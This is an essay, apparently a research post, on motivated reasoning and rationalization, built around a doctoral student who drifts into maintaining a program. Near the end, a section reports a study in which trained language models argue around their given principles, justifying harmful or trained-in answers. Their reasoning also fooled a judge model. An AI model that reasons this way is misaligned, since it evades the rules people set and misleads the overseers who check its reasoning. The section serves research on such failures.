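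The limit suggests that an agent can most easily talk itself into a side goal when the harm to its main goal is spread over many small steps. The student can easily argue for an hour of maintenance, because nobody can see the difference an hour makes to a thesis. She would find it much harder to justify spending the evening before the thesis was due on the program. People who drift into a commitment should therefore also have plenty of arguments for it.

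Critics in the 1970s objected that people might reach convenient conclusions because their earlier beliefs made those conclusions plausible, without wanting them to be true. The student may have honestly underestimated how long maintenance would take. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change what people want while keeping their information the same. Kunda reviews experiments that did this by varying how much people wanted to be accurate. People who expected to justify their judgements to others were less biased, but only if they learned this before they saw the information. If the same applies to the student, telling her at the start of the month that she will have to account for her time should help more than asking for an account at the end.

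### When temptation changes the verdict

Suppose the student resolves one evening to ignore the reports until her chapter is done. An hour later, a stranger who has lost a week's data sends one. She decides that this one is an exception and opens it. Holton calls this *judgement shift*. Temptation has changed her judgement, so she is doing what she now thinks best. Sam, by contrast, kept saying that he should abstain while he drank.

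Holton thinks temptation usually works by changing a person's judgement. Someone sitting near a bar of chocolate starts to want it more, and also begins to believe it will taste better than she had expected, or that her reasons for giving it up are weaker today. Almost every rule has exceptions, so with a little ingenuity she can find one.

Holton's main evidence comes from children. As Joshua May explains in a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller let children choose between getting one treat immediately and waiting for another they liked more. After waiting ten minutes, the children valued the better treat less than they had at the start, but only if they had initially liked the two treats almost equally. In a further study, children gave up soonest under the conditions that had most reduced how much children valued the better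 treat.

In these experiments, the children's evaluation of the treats changed before they gave in, as judgement shift requires. But May points out that Karniol and Miller found only that the better treat lost value, not that the children came to prefer the other one. A child who rates the treats 8 and 7 at first, and 7.3 and 7 after ten minutes, still thinks waiting is better. Holton holds that the shift is typically complete by the time people give in, which may be true but goes beyond what the experiments measured.

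The result may still apply to the student, even though a doctorate is worth far more to her than a thank-you. Holton notes in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that when the reward for holding out is much larger, thinking about it seems to strengthen people's resolve. But at ten at night she is comparing an hour on the chapter with an hour on the reports, and she may value those about equally.

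Holton also discusses Walter Mischel's experiments, in which a child could ring a bell to get one cookie or wait for an adult to return and get two. Mischel expected children to wait longer if they could see what they were waiting for, but they did far worse. The children who succeeded covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Holton thinks seeing the cookies made the children reconsider. A simpler explanation is that the sight of food made them want it more, with no reasoning involved.

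A study of dieters is harder to explain without reasoning. Dieters who planned to immediately freeze any left-overs lost more weight than those who had only the goal of losing weight. When the plan also included the words "because I want to remain slim", the benefit disappeared. Holton thinks the added reason made the dieters reconsider the plan when tempted and find a reason to make an exception. But the longer plan might also have weakened their mental association between left-overs and the freezer. An experimenter could test this by adding a clause of the same length that gives no reason.

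### How much the argument contributes

According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016), Holton thinks judgement shift happens because people foresee that they will probably give in. Believing that you will do something you shouldn't is uncomfortable, and the easiest remedy is to stop believing that you shouldn't. Liberman objects that this doesn't explain why people expect to give in. Holton's explanation also implies that something was already drawing the student to the reports before she began to argue for them, so her reasoning could have come before the act without having started it.

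Liberman proposes that temptation makes it seem to people that they have a reason to do the tempting thing. A recovering alcoholic may believe he has no reason to drink, yet with a bottle in front of him it seems to him that he does. Liberman uses this to criticise Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to reconsider. If a tempted person can't reasonably give in without reconsidering her resolution, it will also seem to her that she has a reason to reconsider, so the second intention is exposed to the same temptation as the first. Liberman suggests that a desire to keep the resolution would protect it better.

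An argument that doesn't make a goal more attractive might still allow an agent to pursue it. In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's stage model, a goal goes forward unless the agent has a belief that blocks it. The student already wants to look after her program, but she believes it would take too much time. If she persuades herself that it won't, nothing blocks the goal any longer. She will then act on her desire, unlike the tortoise, who agreed with everything but sat still for lack of any such desire.

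Her unwritten paper suggests that reasoning can't do much more than this. She accepts that writing the paper would help her career, and the argument for that is stronger than the same argument for the program, but she hasn't written a word. If anything, she reasons against writing it, telling herself that it would be wiser to wait for the right journal.

### When the act comes first

Reasoning might contribute more after the act than before it. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalization as performing an action and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. People often go on to adopt those beliefs and desires.

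Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct. Afterward, the infant may conclude that heights are dangerous, or begin to want to avoid them. This new belief didn't cause the infant to pull back, but it is true, because natural selection shaped the instinct in a world where falls injure infants. Cushman argues that habits and social norms contain useful information in the same way. An agent must turn this information into beliefs and desires before it can use it in planning, and rationalization is one way to do that.

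Applied to the student, the process would have four steps:

1. She answers the first reports because she usually replies to people who ask for help.
2. After forty replies, she looks for a desire that would make sense of them, and concludes that she must care about the program.
3. She begins to care about it.
4. When the site that hosts the program closes, she works out how to move it.

Unlike a habit of replying, a desire that she inferred from her replies could lead her to look for a new site. She would also have acquired the goal without deciding to, which matches how she drifted into it. The second step resembles Wood and Rünger's observation that people tend to infer that they intended what they do often.

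The third step is the doubtful one. Finding it hard to say no would explain the student's forty replies equally well, and it would give her no reason to move the program anywhere. Something other than the replies must determine which explanation she chooses and whether she lives by it.

The new goal might not be a good one either. Cushman considers someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room. Deciding that she never wanted cookies would only add to her mistake. Rationalization is therefore useful only to the extent that people's unreasoned actions tend to be good. The student's habit of answering reports grew because people thanked her quickly, which has little to do with whether maintenance is worth a year of her time. Cushman claims that rationalization helps people on average, which can be true even though it doesn't help her.

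### Objections to Cushman

Altay and Mercier (2020) agree that rationalization is an adaptation but deny that the evidence shows it improves people's reasoning or decisions. They think it protects people's reputations, and that it changes later behaviour because other people hold us to what we have said. On this view, the student keeps maintaining the program because she has told its users how much she cares about it. If a maintainer worked anonymously and never explained herself to anyone, Cushman would still expect her to develop the goal, but on Altay and Mercier's account she would have much less reason to.

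Other critics argue that rationalization is useful because it makes a person more predictable, and so a better partner, even when it makes her beliefs less accurate. Another objection is that people often rationalize *before* they act, while they are still struggling with an urge. If so, judgement shift and Cushman's rationalization may be a single process that can happen before or after the act.

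In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford raises a more basic doubt about how much people rationalise. One of the most familiar kinds of evidence for rationalisation did turn out to have a flaw.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In an experiment that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate the items again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people prefer.

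Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that the same result could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives extra information about what a person already liked. Suppose someone's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a radio, but she happens to rate both at 5 at first. If she is offered one of them, she will probably take the toaster. When she rates them again, the most likely ratings are 6 and 4. The gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 2, although her liking for each item has not changed.

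Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although part of the result can be rescued. The toaster example is still possible, so researchers need experiments in which a choice can't reveal an existing preference. In one that Cushman describes, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People who believed they had chosen Greece came to like it more, and people who believed they had chosen Thailand changed in the opposite direction.

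In a different kind of experiment, people chose between pairs of photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they later saw the same pairs again, they were more likely than before to pick the faces they had originally rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive. Chen and Risen's argument can't easily explain this, because imprecise ratings should move back towards the face a person really preferred.

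In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined experiments designed to avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. The effect therefore appears real, and supports Cushman's claim that people adjust their desires to fit what they believe they have done.

People can come to like Greece more without pursuing a trip there, and the participants didn't have to overcome any obstacle to get what they had supposedly chosen. The experiment with faces comes closest, because a choice people never made affected their later choices. To find out whether this can produce a goal, researchers could trick people into believing they had volunteered for one of two charities, then tell them that its sign-up page had closed. People who had acquired the goal should be more likely to look for another way to help that charity.

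### Why would anyone reason this way?

People argue themselves into things, which is puzzling because a mind that misjudges its own goals ought to do worse. A common explanation is that people defend themselves more convincingly if they believe their own excuses. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, John Wentworth accepts that this explanation fits some cases. For example, someone who promised to pick up their partner at six but stayed talking for two more hours can more easily justify the delay if they believe it was reasonable.

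Wentworth thinks the explanation fails in other cases. Someone playing the computer game *Civilization* alone at ten at night will think that this turn isn't a natural place to stop, even though nobody is there to persuade. People also invent excuses when an apology would plainly serve them better. A defender could say that the player is rehearsing for an imaginary audience, but Wentworth replies that nobody would have predicted the example from the theory.

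Wentworth suggests instead that people have two ways of evaluating plans. An older, short-sighted one looks for anything that will soon feel good, while a more recent one considers the long term. The older evaluator keeps trying out thoughts until one satisfies the newer evaluator enough for the game to continue. He thinks this was never useful in itself and is an accident of having an old and a new kind of planning in the same head.

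One reader objected that gamblers overestimate their chances of winning even though the belief brings them no immediate reward, unless holding it is pleasant. Steven Byrnes replied that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, just as nobody needs to explain why humans can't fly. He thinks people plan by searching for thoughts that seem good, and that a mind that works this way will discover it can deal with an unpleasant possibility by not thinking about it. Anxiety partly corrects this by forcing people's attention back to what they are avoiding. Byrnes also questioned whether only humans engage in motivated reasoning, since it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a mouse does.

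According to another reply, unjustified confidence can be useful when two options are almost equally good, because it can stop a person from wavering between them. This resembles the partisanship that Heckhausen and Gollwitzer expected after a decision, and it would help an agent settle on a goal as well as defend one.

Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* develops an idea close to Byrnes's. If a plan to visit lion country ends in a mauling, the brain should become less likely to make such plans. But if reward also trained the parts of the brain that recognise lions, they would learn not to see lions, because seeing one is unpleasant. Alexander therefore suggests that reward trains behaviour but mostly doesn't train perception. Some activities fall between the two. A person who suspects she is behind on her taxes may learn not to open her accounts,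 because opening them has always felt bad. Alexander speculates that motivated reasoning happens when people form beliefs using parts of the brain that reward can train.

On Alexander's account, the student wouldn't need an argument. Adding up the hours she has spent on the program would be unpleasant, so she would learn not to do it, and she would keep believing that maintenance takes very little time because she never checked. This is a plausible explanation of why drifters don't see the total, though Alexander offers no direct evidence about the brain.

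These explanations make different predictions about when the student will rationalize. If rationalizing serves to persuade others, she should do it more when her supervisor asks about the thesis. If Wentworth is right, she should do it when she is about to close the laptop. Alexander and Byrnes would expect her mostly to avoid the subject. Researchers could test these predictions by asking people with side projects to record their thoughts at random moments, much as the everyday-temptations study recorded desires.

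### Language models that argue around their instructions

Researchers can train an attraction into a language model and then read the model's reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to write out its reasoning before answering. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. In four others, they rewarded it for recommending one kind of option, such as an immediate payoff over a larger later one. The model produced 16 responses to each question, and the researchers used the best and the worst for further training. They went through the training questions ten times.

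They then tested the models on new questions, with instructions that listed principles opposed to what the models had learned. For instance, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs had to follow principles that favoured long-term benefit. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to fit the answers they had been trained to give. One model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and leading them to fight racism. Another chose an immediate payoff on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

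A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also scored 50 examples from one setting, matching the model's score exactly in 27 cases and coming within a point of it in 46. The same pattern appeared whether training had favoured risky options or safe ones, so the models were not just becoming more reckless. But Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on a single small model, so it is unclear how much the results would vary.

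The researchers had rewarded the behaviour before the model saw the principles, so the arguments against those principles didn't create the pursuit. We don't know whether the arguments removed an obstacle to it or merely accompanied an answer the model would have given anyway.

Several details suggest that the written reasoning was decoration. Howe and Carroll believe that the models didn't need it to answer these questions. In the four settings about payoffs and risk, the instructions also asked the model to say which answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. When the researchers told the models to follow the principles rigorously, without first stating a view, the models complied more often on average, but in most settings compliance still fell during training. Arguing from a stated answer may therefore have lowered compliance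 somewhat, but the two sets of instructions were also worded differently.

The arguments could persuade another model. Howe and Carroll had the original, untrained Llama model check whether answers followed the principles. It correctly rejected some answers when it saw them alone, then approved the same answers after reading the reasoning behind them. This happened more often as training progressed. Gemini was fooled less often, at most twice in about 60 examples. These results don't show that the reasoning changed the verdict of the model that wrote it.

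Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from *unfaithful* reasoning, in which the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could accurately record biased thinking. Reading the text can't distinguish the two, so an experimenter would have to intervene, for example by deleting the reasoning and making the model answer immediately. If the model broke the principles just as often, it didn't need the argument. The experimenter could also insert the trained model's argument before an untrained model's answer. If the untrained model then broke the principles, the argument itself would have some influence.

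### Telling a cause from an excuse

One way to tell whether an argument sustains a side goal is to see what the agent does once the argument no longer holds. Suppose the student says she maintains the program because it will help her find a job, and then the employers she has in mind tell her they ignore such projects. If she cuts back, the argument was helping to keep her working on it. If she carries on and starts talking about her duty to the users, the first argument was probably an excuse, and the second may be too.

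Cutting back wouldn't prove that the argument had started the pursuit, because the argument might only have removed an objection to it. Researchers could test this by giving the same argument to people who feel drawn to a side project and to people who don't. If the argument only removes an objection, it should change only the first group's behavior. If it can start a pursuit by itself, some people in the second group should begin one too.

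When the reasoning comes after the act, removing the original habit is more informative. If the student inferred from her habit of replying that she cares about the program, she should keep looking after it once the habit is gone, for instance after somebody else has answered the mail for a month. An inferred goal should also lead her to do things the habit never did. Suppose she says she does all this so that strangers can trust their data, then discovers that most of their errors come from a badly written manual. She dislikes writing documentation, and nobody has ever thanked her for it. If her stated reason has become a goal, she should start on the manual anyway.
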